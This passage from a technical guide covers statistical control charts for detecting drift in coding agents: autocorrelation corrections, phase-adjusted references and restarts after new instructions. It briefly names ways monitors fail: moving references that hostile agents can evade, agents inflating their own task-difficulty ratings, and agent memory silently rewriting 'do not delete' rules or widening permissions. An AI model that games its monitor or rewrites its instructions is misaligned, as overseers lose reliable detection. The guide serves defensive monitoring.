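Despite the stricter limits, separate charts can detect a violation faster than a chart of the average. In the earlier example with 13 equally weighted rules, one lasting violation was a shift of 0.77 standard deviations, which a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 7.1 takes about 24 steps to detect. Suppose instead that each rule has its own pass/fail CUSUM, tuned to a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%, and the 13 charts share the 5% false-alarm budget. Each chart then needs an average run length of about 104,000 checks, which a limit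 of ln(104,000), or 11.6, on the log-likelihood ratio is enough to guarantee. Every failed check adds 1.61, so if the violation makes every later check fail, the alarm comes after eight checks and shows the user which rule the agent broke.

That guarantee assumes that failures in normal work are independent of one another. If an accidental mistake stays in the repository and fails the same check eight times in a row, it raises the same alarm as drift would.

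## Correcting for steps that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the agent in the refactoring example sometimes breaks a rule by accident. At each edit, it has a 1% chance of breaking an intact rule and a 19% chance of repairing a broken one. A check of the repository then fails 5% of the time, the normal failure rate assumed for the pass/fail charts, but the failures come in runs. A 400-edit session contains about four accidental violations, and each has a 23% chance of lasting at least eight checks, which is enough to trigger an alarm. More than half of drift-free sessions would raise a false alarm on this one rule, although its share of the false-alarm budget was 0.4%.

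Scores are autocorrelated when they depend on the scores shortly before them. When this autocorrelation is positive, as it is here, a chart designed for independent scores raises too many false alarms.

### Why an agent's scores are autocorrelated

Errors at different steps are correlated partly because the model produces each step from the record of earlier ones, so a wrong assumption at step 50 is still part of the input at step 51. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and they find such correlation in runs of up to 50 steps by agents built on four models.

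Errors also stay in the files until somebody repairs them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites annotations of 1,794 coding-agent sessions in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. A score computed over the whole repository counts the same error again after every edit in between.

The third cause is how the score is calculated. If the score is the average of the last 20 checks, two neighbouring values share 19 of them, and their correlation is 0.95 even if the checks are independent. This is easy to avoid by giving the CUSUM the individual results instead of a moving average, since a CUSUM already accumulates evidence over time.

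Nobody appears to have published the autocorrelation of a drift score in coding-agent sessions. The closest detailed measurements come from chatbot conversations. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, computed 66 scores for each turn of 202 conversations with four chatbots and correlated each score with its value on the previous turn. The average correlation was 0.91 for running totals, 0.71 for moving averages, 0.17 for measures of how far the text's embedding had moved since the previous turn, and 0.05 for measures based on timestamps. One user supplied 79% of the data, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere, but the types of score ranked in the same order in three public collections of dialogue.

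Correlation between successive values varies just as widely at the level of single tokens. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.06 between the uncertainty of one token and the next. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, found 0.94 for the output of a recurrent network that estimates whether a model has begun to hallucinate. Outside coding, *World Model Science* (2026) reports that agents' errors remain related over long stretches of a 64-step puzzle. Anyone charting a coding agent will have to measure the autocorrelation of the chosen score on past sessions.

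### How much correlation raises the false-alarm rate

The usual starting point is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). Each score carries over a fraction φ of the last departure from the mean and adds something new:

dₜ = φdₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The new parts eₜ are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − φ², which keeps the variance of dₜ at 1. Scores j steps apart then have a correlation of φʲ. With φ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 at one step, 0.25 at two and 0.03 at five.

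A CUSUM adds scores up, so what matters is the variance of a sum. For n independent scores it is n. For correlated scores, every pair adds its covariance as well:

Var(d₁ + … + dₙ) = n + 2 Σ (n − j)φʲ ≈ n(1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = n(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The sum runs over j from 1 to n − 1, and the approximation holds when n is large. The factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) is the long-run variance of the score. It is 3 for φ = 0.5, 9 for φ = 0.8 and 19 for φ = 0.9. Long sums of correlated scores therefore tend to move much further from zero than sums of independent ones, even though the individual scores have the same variance.

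This dependence also makes the reference period less informative. With φ = 0.5, 100 steps give an estimate of the normal mean only as precise as 33 independent steps would, so its standard error is 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.10. In Schessl's example, a conversation of 500 turns with a correlation of 0.94 provides about as much information as 15 independent turns.

To estimate the effect on false alarms, we can treat the CUSUM as a sum of independent scores with a variance of 3 per step. Dividing both constants by √3 puts them back in standard units, so k = 0.5 becomes 0.289 and h = 7.1 becomes 4.10. Siegmund's formula then gives

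b = 4.10 + 1.166 = 5.27, and L ≈ (e^3.04 − 3.04 − 1) ÷ 0.167 ≈ 100

Under independence, the average run length was 7,800. At 100 steps, about 98% of drift-free 400-step sessions would raise a false alarm, not 5%.

This approximation overstates the effect of dependence, because the variance of a sum approaches three times its independent value only over long stretches. Over five steps with φ = 0.5, the variance is 11.1, compared with 15 by the long-run formula. The difference matters because many false alarms build up over fairly short climbs. Published run lengths give a rough idea of the size of the error.

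Johnson and Bagshaw studied the CUSUM on autocorrelated data in 1974 and concluded that it is "not robust with respect to departures from independence". In *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997), VanBrackle and Reynolds calculated run lengths for a model in which the underlying level follows an AR(1) process with coefficient φ and each observation adds an independent measurement error. This model suits a coding agent scored by a second model, because the state of the work persists between steps while the second model's scoring errors may not. If ψ is the share of the variance that comes from the underlying level, scores j steps apart have a correlation of ψφʲ.

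*Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* (Tyagi and Yadav, 2021) lists the limits that give a CUSUM with k = 0.5 an average run length of about 370 under this model. The fifth column below shows the long-run-variance approximation applied to the same limits.

| φ | ψ | Correlation of neighbours | Limit h for a run length of 370 | Run length by the approximation | Delay, shift of 1 SD |
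|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | – | 0 | 4.1 | 370 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 5.60 | 219 | 11.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 6.78 | 189 | 14.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 9.95 | 88 | 23.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 14.65 | 95 | 32.8 |

The approximation is too low by a factor of about two for φ = 0.4 and about four for φ = 0.8. The chart in the φ = 0.5 example is unusable even if the run length is really 200 and not 100, because 86% of drift-free sessions would still raise a false alarm.

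The middle rows also show that the correlation between neighbouring steps isn't enough to choose a limit. The two correlations are almost the same (0.36 and 0.40), but the second row needs a limit of 9.95 rather than 6.78 because its correlation fades much more slowly. A user who measured 0.40 and assumed an AR(1) process would calculate a long-run variance of 2.3, when it is actually 5.

### Widening the limits

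The simplest correction is to keep the chart and raise h until false alarms are rare enough again. For φ = 0.5, the approximation gives h ≈ 19.5 for a 5% false-alarm probability over 400 steps. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 37 steps to detect, compared with 14.5 for independent scores, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 155 steps instead of 68. Since the approximation exaggerates the effect of correlation, a somewhat lower limit would probably be enough.

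The limit has to rise so much because each increase lengthens the average run less when scores are correlated. With k = 0.5, adding 1 to h multiplies the average run length by about 2.7 if scores are independent, but by only about 1.4 if φ = 0.5. In Itkin's hallucination detector, where the correlation was 0.94, the run length grew with the limit at about one twenty-second of the rate calculated for independent scores.

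Itkin's results also give a reason not to use the long-run formula to predict delay when scores are very strongly correlated. The formula predicted that the detector would take about 126 tokens to notice a hallucination, but it took 11.5 tokens in the cases it caught. The score stayed correlated for about 22 tokens, so the alarm came before the long-run variance applied. Part of the difference may come from the missed cases, since the detector caught only 24% of hallucinations at that setting. For a coding agent whose score changes slowly, it is better to measure the delay on recorded sessions than to calculate it.

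An EWMA chart needs a smaller adjustment and has an exact formula for it. Under an AR(1) process, the variance of the average grows by the factor

(1 + φ(1 − λ)) ÷ (1 − φ(1 − λ))

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 this is 2.33, so the settled limits have to be about 1.5 times as wide. In *Some properties of the EWMA control chart in the presence of autocorrelation*, Schmid and Schöne (1997) proved that if none of the correlations is negative, an EWMA chart adapted to correlated data in this way is more likely to get through a given number of steps without a false alarm than it would be with independent scores. But the proof assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution or a closely related one, and a score made up of a few rules does not. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that the EWMA's ability to detect shifts is fairly robust to correlation.

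### Charting batches of steps

Another approach is to average the scores over non-overlapping batches and chart one value per batch. Steps in neighbouring batches are closely related only near the boundary, so the correlation between the batch averages falls as the batches grow. With φ = 0.5, it is 0.17 for batches of five steps and 0.08 for batches of ten.

Some correlation remains between batches, and ignoring it leads to more false alarms. If a user sets the limit for batches of five as though they were independent, aiming for a 5% false-alarm probability over 400 steps, the true probability is about 19% by the long-run approximation. For batches of ten, it is about 10%. When the limit is corrected for the remaining correlation, the chart with batches of five takes about 37 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation, the same as the chart with wider limits. The batched chart can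 also raise an alarm only at the end of a batch, which delays the response to a sudden, severe failure.

Scoring only every fifth step removes almost all the correlation, since 0.5⁵ is about 0.03, but it discards four fifths of the scores. The same shift then takes about 55 steps to detect. Tyagi and Yadav mention this loss of information as the drawback of sampling less often. Scoring fewer steps may still be the right choice if each score requires a call to an expensive judge, because scores from five consecutive steps provide much less than five times the information of one score.

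### Charting forecast errors

In 1988, Alwan and Roberts proposed instead fitting a time-series model to the measurements, forecasting each value from the previous ones, and charting the forecast errors. Wardell, in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, analyses the version that plots these errors on a Shewhart chart. If the model is right, the errors are independent when nothing has changed, so the usual control limits apply.

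For an AR(1) process, the forecast of dₜ is φdₜ₋₁. Dividing the forecast error by its standard deviation gives the value to chart:

rₜ = (dₜ − φdₜ₋₁) ÷ √(1 − φ²)

Now suppose that drift raises the mean of dₜ from 0 to δ and keeps it there. At the first affected step, the forecast still relies on a normal score, so the mean of the error is δ/√(1 − φ²). From the second step on, the forecast includes a share φ of the shift, and only the rest shows up as an error:

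mean of rₜ = δ(1 − φ) ÷ √(1 − φ²) = δ√((1 − φ)/(1 + φ))

With φ = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the first forecast error has a mean of 1.15 and every later one a mean of 0.58, because the forecast has by then adjusted to half of the drift. With φ = 0.8, the mean falls from 1.67 to 0.33.

A Shewhart chart of forecast errors is therefore much more likely to detect a shift on the first error after it than on any later one. For φ = 0.5 and a shift of three standard deviations, the first error has a 68% chance of passing an upper limit of 3, and each later error has only a 10% chance. Zhang (1999) notes in *Comparisons of Control Charts* that a Shewhart chart of forecast errors sometimes detects less than a chart of the original data.

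A CUSUM of the forecast errors does better because it adds up many errors of 0.58, but its allowance, k, has to match the smaller shift. With k = 0.29 and h = 11.3, the chart keeps the session false-alarm probability at 5% and detects the drift in about 35 steps. With k left at 0.5 and h at 7.1, detection takes about ten steps longer.

The 35 steps are close to the 37 for a chart with wider limits because both charts have to detect a shift of the same relative size. A shift of one standard deviation is 1/√3, or 0.58, of the long-run standard deviation, which is also the size of the shift that remains in the forecast errors. Each score partly repeats the last one and so adds less new information, and no choice of chart can make up for that.

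This seems to contradict a result that Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, take from Moustakides. If only the mean of an AR(1) process changes, the likelihood-ratio CUSUM becomes an ordinary CUSUM of the forecast errors and is optimal in Lorden's sense. Polunchenko and Raghavan therefore call the correlation "completely irrelevant", but they measure the change by its effect on the forecast errors. When φ is larger, the same drop in the agent's average score has a smaller effect on those errors, so it still takes longer to detect. In their model, the score also moves gradually to its new level, without the large first error. That may describe an agent whose work slowly gets worse, while an agent that suddenly breaks a rule and leaves it broken would produce the large first error.

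The approach extends to pass/fail checks. Xie suggests looking for changes in the distribution of a score given its past. For the accident-prone agent at the start of this section, that means using the probability that a check fails when the previous one also failed, which is 81% in normal work. Suppose that a drifting agent breaks the rule five times as often and never repairs it. A new failure still adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the sum, but each repeated one adds only ln(1/0.81), or 0.21. With the earlier limit of 11.6, an alarm then takes 49 failed checks in a row instead of eight. Only about one accident in 25,000 would last that long, so false alarms practically disappear. However, an agent that has broken a rule makes 41 more edits before the alarm, because a lasting violation looks just like an accident until it has lasted longer than nearly all accidents do.

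Forecasting also depends on a good model. *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods for Autocorrelated Data* warns that errors in the time-series model often strongly affect both forecast-error charts and charts with adjusted limits. Suppose a user estimates φ as 0.3 when it is 0.5 and designs the CUSUM of forecast errors accordingly. The forecast errors remain correlated, and by the long-run approximation the session false-alarm probability rises from the intended 5% to about 40%. Estimating φ takes many scores, which are easier to collect from automatic telemetry than from a judge. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), for example, computes its telemetry in under a millisecond per step.

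### Replaying whole sessions

Setting h from the highest CUSUM value in each recorded drift-free session, as in the previous section, requires none of these models. The limit reflects even errors that stay in the repository for 100 steps, which a simple AR(1) model fitted to neighbouring scores would miss.

Resampling whole sessions also preserves lasting differences between sessions, which a correlation formula leaves out. Some sessions score lower than others throughout, perhaps because the task is harder. Schessl looked for scores associated with manipulative replies and similar labels, and found 65 associations that looked significant when every turn was treated as independent. All 65 remained significant under a formula based on the correlation between neighbouring turns, but only 35 did when Schessl resampled whole conversations. For two of the running totals, more than half of all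 variation was between conversations rather than within them.

The main drawback is the amount of data required, since each session supplies only one maximum, however long it is. If a user has only a few long sessions, a block bootstrap can create artificial ones by drawing blocks of consecutive scores at random and joining them. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets the limit of a CUSUM this way, raising it when the average run length is too short and lowering it when the run length is too long. The blocks must be much longer than the correlation lasts, because every join breaks the dependence. Blocks of 20 steps would suit φ = 0.5, but not a repository score in which one mistake can persist for 50 edits. A few sessions are also too few to estimate how much sessions differ, no matter how many blocks a user draws from them.

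Replay corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't speed up detection. If the chart uses the raw score and φ is 0.5, the delay will still be around 35 steps. But replay works with any chart, so a user can chart forecast errors and set the limit by replay. A poor estimate of φ then makes the chart slower but doesn't multiply the false alarms. This combination seems the safest correction for a coding agent, whose scores are unlikely to follow any textbook model.

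### Checking the correction

A correlogram shows the correlation between scores one step apart, two steps apart and so on. For n scores with mean d̄, the value at lag j is

ρ̂ⱼ = Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄) ÷ Σ (dₜ − d̄)²

If the scores are independent, about 95% of these values fall within ±1.96/√n, or ±0.10 for a 400-step session. The rest fall outside by chance.

The shape of the raw score's correlogram helps choose the correction. In an AR(1) process, the autocorrelations shrink by the same factor at every lag. If the first autocorrelation is already low but the next ones shrink slowly, the score probably contains measurement error, as in VanBrackle and Reynolds' model. A straight line that reaches zero at lag 20 suggests a 20-step moving average. The autocorrelations also give the long-run variance directly, as 1 + 2(ρ̂₁ + ρ̂₂ + …), where the sum stops once they are indistinguishable from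 zero. Short sessions tend to give autocorrelations that are too low, so averaging the correlograms of many sessions is better than relying on one.

After correcting by batching or forecasting, the user should redraw the correlogram for the values the chart uses. It should now be flat. This test doesn't apply to wider limits or replay, because they change only the limit and leave the scores correlated.

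The forecasting model can also stop fitting during a session. *Physics-Informed Drift Diagnosis for Laser-Plasma Accelerator Operations* (2026) describes a running check for this, built for a physics instrument. It computes the correlation between neighbouring forecast errors in separate windows of 40. Positive values in several windows in a row suggest drift, and negative ones suggest that the model needs refitting. Both effects can occur together and cancel out, so a value near zero doesn't rule out either one. Chance alone can also produce values within about ±0.31 in a window of 40, so the check can miss substantial correlation.

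The more important test is to run the finished chart on drift-free sessions that weren't used to choose φ, k or h, and count how many raise an alarm. If the target is a false alarm in 5% of sessions, about two out of 40 should raise one. A chart that meets this target would raise alarms in five or more of the 40 sessions only 5% of the time, while a chart with a true false-alarm probability of 20% would do so 92% of the time. Repeated alarms in the same session should count once, since one bad stretch can set off the chart several times.

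If the forecast errors are uncorrelated but too many held-out sessions still raise alarms, autocorrelation is probably not the cause. The normal level of the score may differ between sessions or between phases of the work, and modelling the dependence between neighbouring steps does not correct for that.

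## Allowing for legitimate changes in the work

A drift score can fall while the agent is doing what the user asked. The agent may have moved from editing to reading, reached a harder part of the job or received new instructions. Statisticians call a score non-stationary when its normal mean or spread changes over time. A control chart has to allow for these changes to avoid raising alarms on ordinary work, but if it adapts to every change, it will treat drift as normal too.

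### Why the normal level moves

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. After a request, the agents typically read and searched first, then edited files and ran builds. Any score that depends on the kind of activity will shift when the agent moves from reading to editing. But agents can also return to an earlier phase. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes agents that go back from testing to repair when a test still fails or an edge case breaks the fix, so you can't tell which phase an agent is in from the step number alone.

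Work later in a run also tends to be harder. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 tasks in which a user extends a piece of software over two to eight stages while every earlier requirement stays in force. The average number of test groups that must pass grows from 1.15 at the first stage to 4.11 at the last. As with the strict score for long lists of rules, the chance of passing every group falls as the number of groups grows, even if the agent works as well as before.

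In SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own code, Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of checkpoints passing the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a project, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The share of lines changed fell from 97.4% early on to 29.5% late because there was more old code to keep. A control chart of the share of lines changed would therefore show a large shift even if the agent followed its specification exactly.

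Users also change what they want. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label sessions in which users redirected the goal midway, and it found this in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and in 8.0% of the others. New details are probably much more common than new goals. In Feng and colleagues' tasks, 85 of the 147 requirement groups that came after the first stage depended on information the agent could not have had earlier. Other people can change the work too. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of mid-task changes, includes cases where colleagues edit code the agent depends on and cases where a tool's interface changes and earlier calls stop working.

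### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference takes the normal mean and standard deviation from one early period and keeps them, while a moving reference recalculates them at every step from the last w scores. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two on a simulated group of five GPT-4o-mini agents. Each agent had a memory of questions and answers and could learn more by asking the others. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time. A Shewhart chart tracked one number summarising the group's answers at each iteration.

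With a fixed reference from iterations 100 to 300, the number fell steadily below the reference mean as the agents learned, and the chart kept raising alarms. With a moving reference of 200 iterations, the number stayed mostly within the limits. The movement was useful. Agents that did not replace old answers settled into a fixed pattern while their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, the level of guessing, so a steady number can come from an agent that is failing to keep up.

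The experiment involved answering questions, not writing code. The summary number at each iteration also depended on later iterations as well as earlier ones, so a live monitor would need a version that uses only the iterations so far.

Helm and colleagues also prove a lemma about what a moving reference costs. Suppose that the mean score shifts by δ and stays there. After j steps, j of the w scores in the window come from after the shift, so the reference mean has moved by δj/w. The gap that remains visible is

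δ(1 − j/w)

After w steps the gap is zero, and the chance of an alarm is the same as before the shift. This is because the chart divides the difference between the latest score and the reference mean by the reference standard deviation, and adding the same constant to all the scores leaves that ratio unchanged. The lemma assumes that the scores are independent and that the shift affects only their mean.

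A CUSUM built on the same reference doesn't escape, since it adds up the same ratios. It keeps only what it gathered while the window was filling with shifted scores. During that time the gap exceeds the allowance k for w(1 − k/δ) steps, by an average of (δ − k)/2, so the sum rises by about

w(δ − k)² ÷ 2δ

For a shift of one standard deviation and k = 0.5, the expected sum peaks at 25 with a 200-step window and 2.5 with a 20-step window. If the alarm limit is 7.1, the 200-step chart raises an alarm after about 15 steps, almost as soon as a chart with a fixed reference, while the 20-step chart will usually miss the shift. Even with the 200-step window, the sum later falls back to zero although the agent has not recovered, so a user who dismisses the alarm may not get another.

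Gradual drift is harder to detect. Suppose the score falls steadily by one standard deviation over 800 steps, perhaps because each compaction drops another detail. The mean of the previous 200 scores lags about 100 steps behind the latest score, so the gap between them is only 100/800, or about 0.13 standard deviations, for most of the decline. By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 7.1 has roughly a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm during those 800 steps, compared with one in ten if nothing changes. With a fixed reference from before the decline, the CUSUM would usually raise an alarm by about the halfway point.

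A short window also gives a noisy reference. With a 20-step window, limits at three standard deviations produce a false alarm on 0.9% of steps, compared with the usual 0.27%, according to a formula in Helm and colleagues' paper. The researchers prove that a moving reference is not secure against hostile agents, and they conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and still detect every adversary.

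Hospitals have faced the same problem. In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998) compared deaths after heart surgery with expected rates that they updated based on recent performance. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, point out that this updating helps if the first estimate is poor, but may hide small, gradual changes.

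### A target from the specification

One solution is to compare the agent with its instructions instead of its past behaviour. For a rule that a script can check, the user decides which failure rate is tolerable, say 5%, and which would justify an interruption, say 25%. The pass/fail CUSUM needs only these two rates as its reference. If the agent slowly gets worse, the evidence accumulates, because the tolerable rate stays at 5%. If the user withdraws the rule, the monitor stops checking it.

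*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a stricter definition of this kind. It uses a set of reference runs that are faithful to the task, and drift begins at the step from which the agent's run no longer matches any of them. This definition allows for several correct ways of doing a job and doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. However, nobody could list every faithful run for a large refactoring, so a list of rules is more practical there.

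A specification also doesn't include the rate at which a competent agent makes mistakes. Across the 12 models that Feng and colleagues tested, 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed when rechecked at a later stage. Setting the tolerable rate near zero would trigger alarms for ordinary mistakes, while setting it at 11% would mean accepting a good deal of broken work. Scores such as the number of retries or the similarity between two texts have no target in the specification, so they still need a reference from past sessions.

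### Separate expected values for each kind of work

Steiner and colleagues faced a version of this problem with 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. Some patients were much more likely to die than others, and the most experienced surgeons tended to operate on the sickest. The researchers used the first two years of data and the Parsonnet score, a standard measure based on age, diabetes and other factors, to estimate each patient's risk of death. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

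Their risk-adjusted CUSUM gives every operation its own expected value. Let p be the estimated risk of death and R the increase in the odds that the chart should detect, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Each operation then adds a log-likelihood ratio to the sum:

- a death adds ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp))
- a survival adds −ln(1 − p + Rp), which is negative

In a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds more to the running score when the patient's risk was low. The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50, whose risk is about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

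Adjusting for patients' risk removed two misleading alarms from the ordinary CUSUM. One indicated that trainee surgeons, whose patients had a death rate of 2.5% compared with 6.6% overall, were performing unusually well. The other indicated that one experienced surgeon was performing badly. With an average of about 9,600 operations between false alarms, the adjusted chart took an average of 215 operations to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for a chart that added up observed minus expected deaths.

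Steiner and Woodall (2016) also found in later simulations, reported in *Debate*, that the risk-adjusted CUSUM detected changes better than the variable life adjusted display, a common chart in surgery. Simpler charts are easier to read, however. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* that surgeons without statistical training can interpret a plot of observed minus expected outcomes.

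The same formula works for an agent's pass/fail checks. A rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25% multiplies the odds of failure by 6.33. On a harder type of task that normally fails 30% of the time, multiplying the odds by the same factor raises the failure rate to 73%. A failure on the harder task therefore adds 0.89 to the CUSUM instead of 1.61, and a pass subtracts 0.96 instead of 0.24.

For a graded score, the adjustment is to standardise each step with the mean and standard deviation of its own phase:

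dₜ = (μ_phase − Sₜ) ÷ σ_phase

The session log already contains enough information to label the phases. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) labels each turn as locating code, reproducing a bug, fixing it, verifying the fix, or other work, mostly based on the tool the agent uses. For example, reading a file counts as locating code, and running the tests counts as verifying the fix.

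#### Example: reading, editing and testing

Suppose that a second model grades from 0 to 1 how directly each step serves the user's instructions. In past sessions without drift, the grades had these values:

| Phase | Share of steps | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 40% | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Editing | 40% | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Testing | 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| All steps together | 100% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

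In the session below, the agent reads normally for four steps, then its edits score about 0.10 lower than usual. Both CUSUM charts use k = 0.5 and h = 7.1. One standardises every score with the overall mean and standard deviation, and the other uses the mean and standard deviation for the score's phase.

| Step | Phase | Score | dₜ, overall | CUSUM, overall | dₜ, by phase | CUSUM, by phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
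| 1 | Reading | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Reading | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Reading | 0.66 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | Reading | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | Editing | 0.81 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Editing | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | Testing | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 | Editing | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 9 | Editing | 0.82 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
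| 10 | Editing | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 11 | Testing | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 12 | Editing | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

The unadjusted chart climbs while the agent is reading normally and returns to zero while the agent is drifting. About 25 consecutive steps of ordinary reading would trigger a false alarm. The poor edits don't register because they score close to the overall mean of 0.80. The phase-adjusted chart stays at zero during the reading and raises an alarm at step 12, the eighth step after the drift begins.

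#### What the adjustment can hide

Each phase needs its own reference mean, and even with 100 independent steps per phase, the estimated mean can be wrong by enough to raise the false-alarm rate considerably. Splitting the work into three phases and four levels of difficulty would require 12 sets of reference data.

The adjustment can also be wrong or open to manipulation. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score leaves out the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries. Surgeons rate this difficulty using their own judgement, and a surgeon who rated it too high would always appear to do better than expected. An agent that rates the difficulty of its own task could gain the same advantage, so the labels should come from the tool log or the user's request.

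Adjusting for the wrong factor can hide the drift. If a user takes the 35.5% pass rate late in SlopCodeBench projects as the expected value for late work, the baseline will include any damage from the agents' own earlier decisions. Şenol avoided this by grading each question's difficulty by its content, such as the number of events to track. At the same level of difficulty, accuracy was still 0.118 lower in the second half of a long conversation than in the first. Expected values should therefore depend on what the user asked for, not on how far the session has run.

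Phase adjustment also misses an agent that does each kind of work normally but in the wrong proportions. If an agent keeps reading files when the user has asked for an edit, each step may still score as normal for the reading phase. Detecting this requires a separate chart of how much time the agent spends in each phase.

### Restarting after new instructions

When the user changes the instructions, the scoring rules have to change too, and evidence about a withdrawn rule no longer matters. The monitor can then reset the affected CUSUM to zero. Steiner and colleagues propose a similar restart after surgeons change their procedure, to find out whether the change worked.

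Many user messages don't justify restarting the chart. Feng and colleagues distinguish evolution feedback, which adds or clarifies a requirement, from completion feedback, which reports that the agent has not met an existing one. In their example, a user of a drawing program adds a requirement by asking for connecting lines that reroute when someone drags a shape. If the user later complains that a line stayed in its old position, the requirement hasn't changed, and the complaint is evidence that the agent failed to meet it. Restarting the chart then would erase the record of a failure the user has just confirmed.

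*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, divides pushback into corrections, rejections, interruptions and redirections. Only redirections change the approach or the task by definition, though a correction may also contain a new instruction. The distinction matters because pushback is common. Baumann and colleagues found it after about 46% of prompts, in sessions with about nine tool calls per prompt. Restarting the chart after every pushback would therefore leave an average of only about 19 tool calls between restarts. With h = 7.1, the chart takes about 68 steps to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, so it would rarely detect one before the next restart.

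When only one instruction changes, the monitor does not need to restart every chart. For tasks with a revised goal, *SWE-Shift* requires the agent to follow the new goal while still meeting the requirements that remain in force. If each rule has its own chart, the monitor can restart only the chart for the changed rule. With a single combined chart, restarting when the sum is 5 discards about ten steps of evidence for a shift of one standard deviation. The monitor should also avoid estimating a new normal mean from the steps just after the change, because if the agent has misunderstood the new instruction, its mistake would be treated as normal.

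Every restart needs a record of who authorised the change. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* gives examples of instructions that change without the user's consent. In one, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in the agent's memory. In another, permission to inspect a production configuration becomes permission to edit it. A monitor that reads its rules from the agent's latest summary would treat these as new instructions and restart the chart just as drift begins.

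The record should therefore be stored outside the session and contain the user's exact words, the step, and the rule before and after the change. It should also identify the request the change belongs to. *SWE-Shift* includes cases where information comes from another request, branch or session, and applying that information to the wrong one would change the rules by mistake.

The method still depends on identifying which messages change the instructions, and models do this imperfectly. Baumann and colleagues used a model to sort messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and everything else, and its labels matched the human labels on 67 of 100 messages. When the only question was whether a message was pushback, they matched on 79. Asking the user to confirm each proposed rule change would prevent many wrong restarts but interrupt the user more often.

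### A reference from other sessions

Some sessions have no good reference period. In Şenol's long conversations, for example, accuracy fell before any reference period existed. The same problem arises if a new model takes over a session that has already drifted. The normal mean then has to come from other sessions or from the specification.

Other sessions are hard to use as a baseline because drift-free sessions differ from one another. Suppose the average score of a drift-free session has a standard deviation across sessions that is half the standard deviation within a session. About one drift-free session in six then averages at least half a within-session standard deviation below the overall average. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 7.1 would raise a false alarm within 400 steps in nearly all of these sessions.

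Setting the limit by replaying past sessions would restore the false-alarm rate, but it would make detection very slow. The lowest 5% of good sessions are at least 0.82 standard deviations below average, so their sums climb by 0.32 or more per step and reach about 130 by step 400. With h = 130, the chart needs about 260 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation in an average session.

Matching sessions by language, type of task and model can reduce these differences. If it halves them, the lowest 5% start at about 0.41 standard deviations below average. That is less than the allowance, so most of those sums no longer climb steadily. Matching doesn't help if every past session gets worse after its first compaction, because their average includes that decline and a new session that declines in the same way will look normal.

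## Sequential tests that bound false alarms over a whole session

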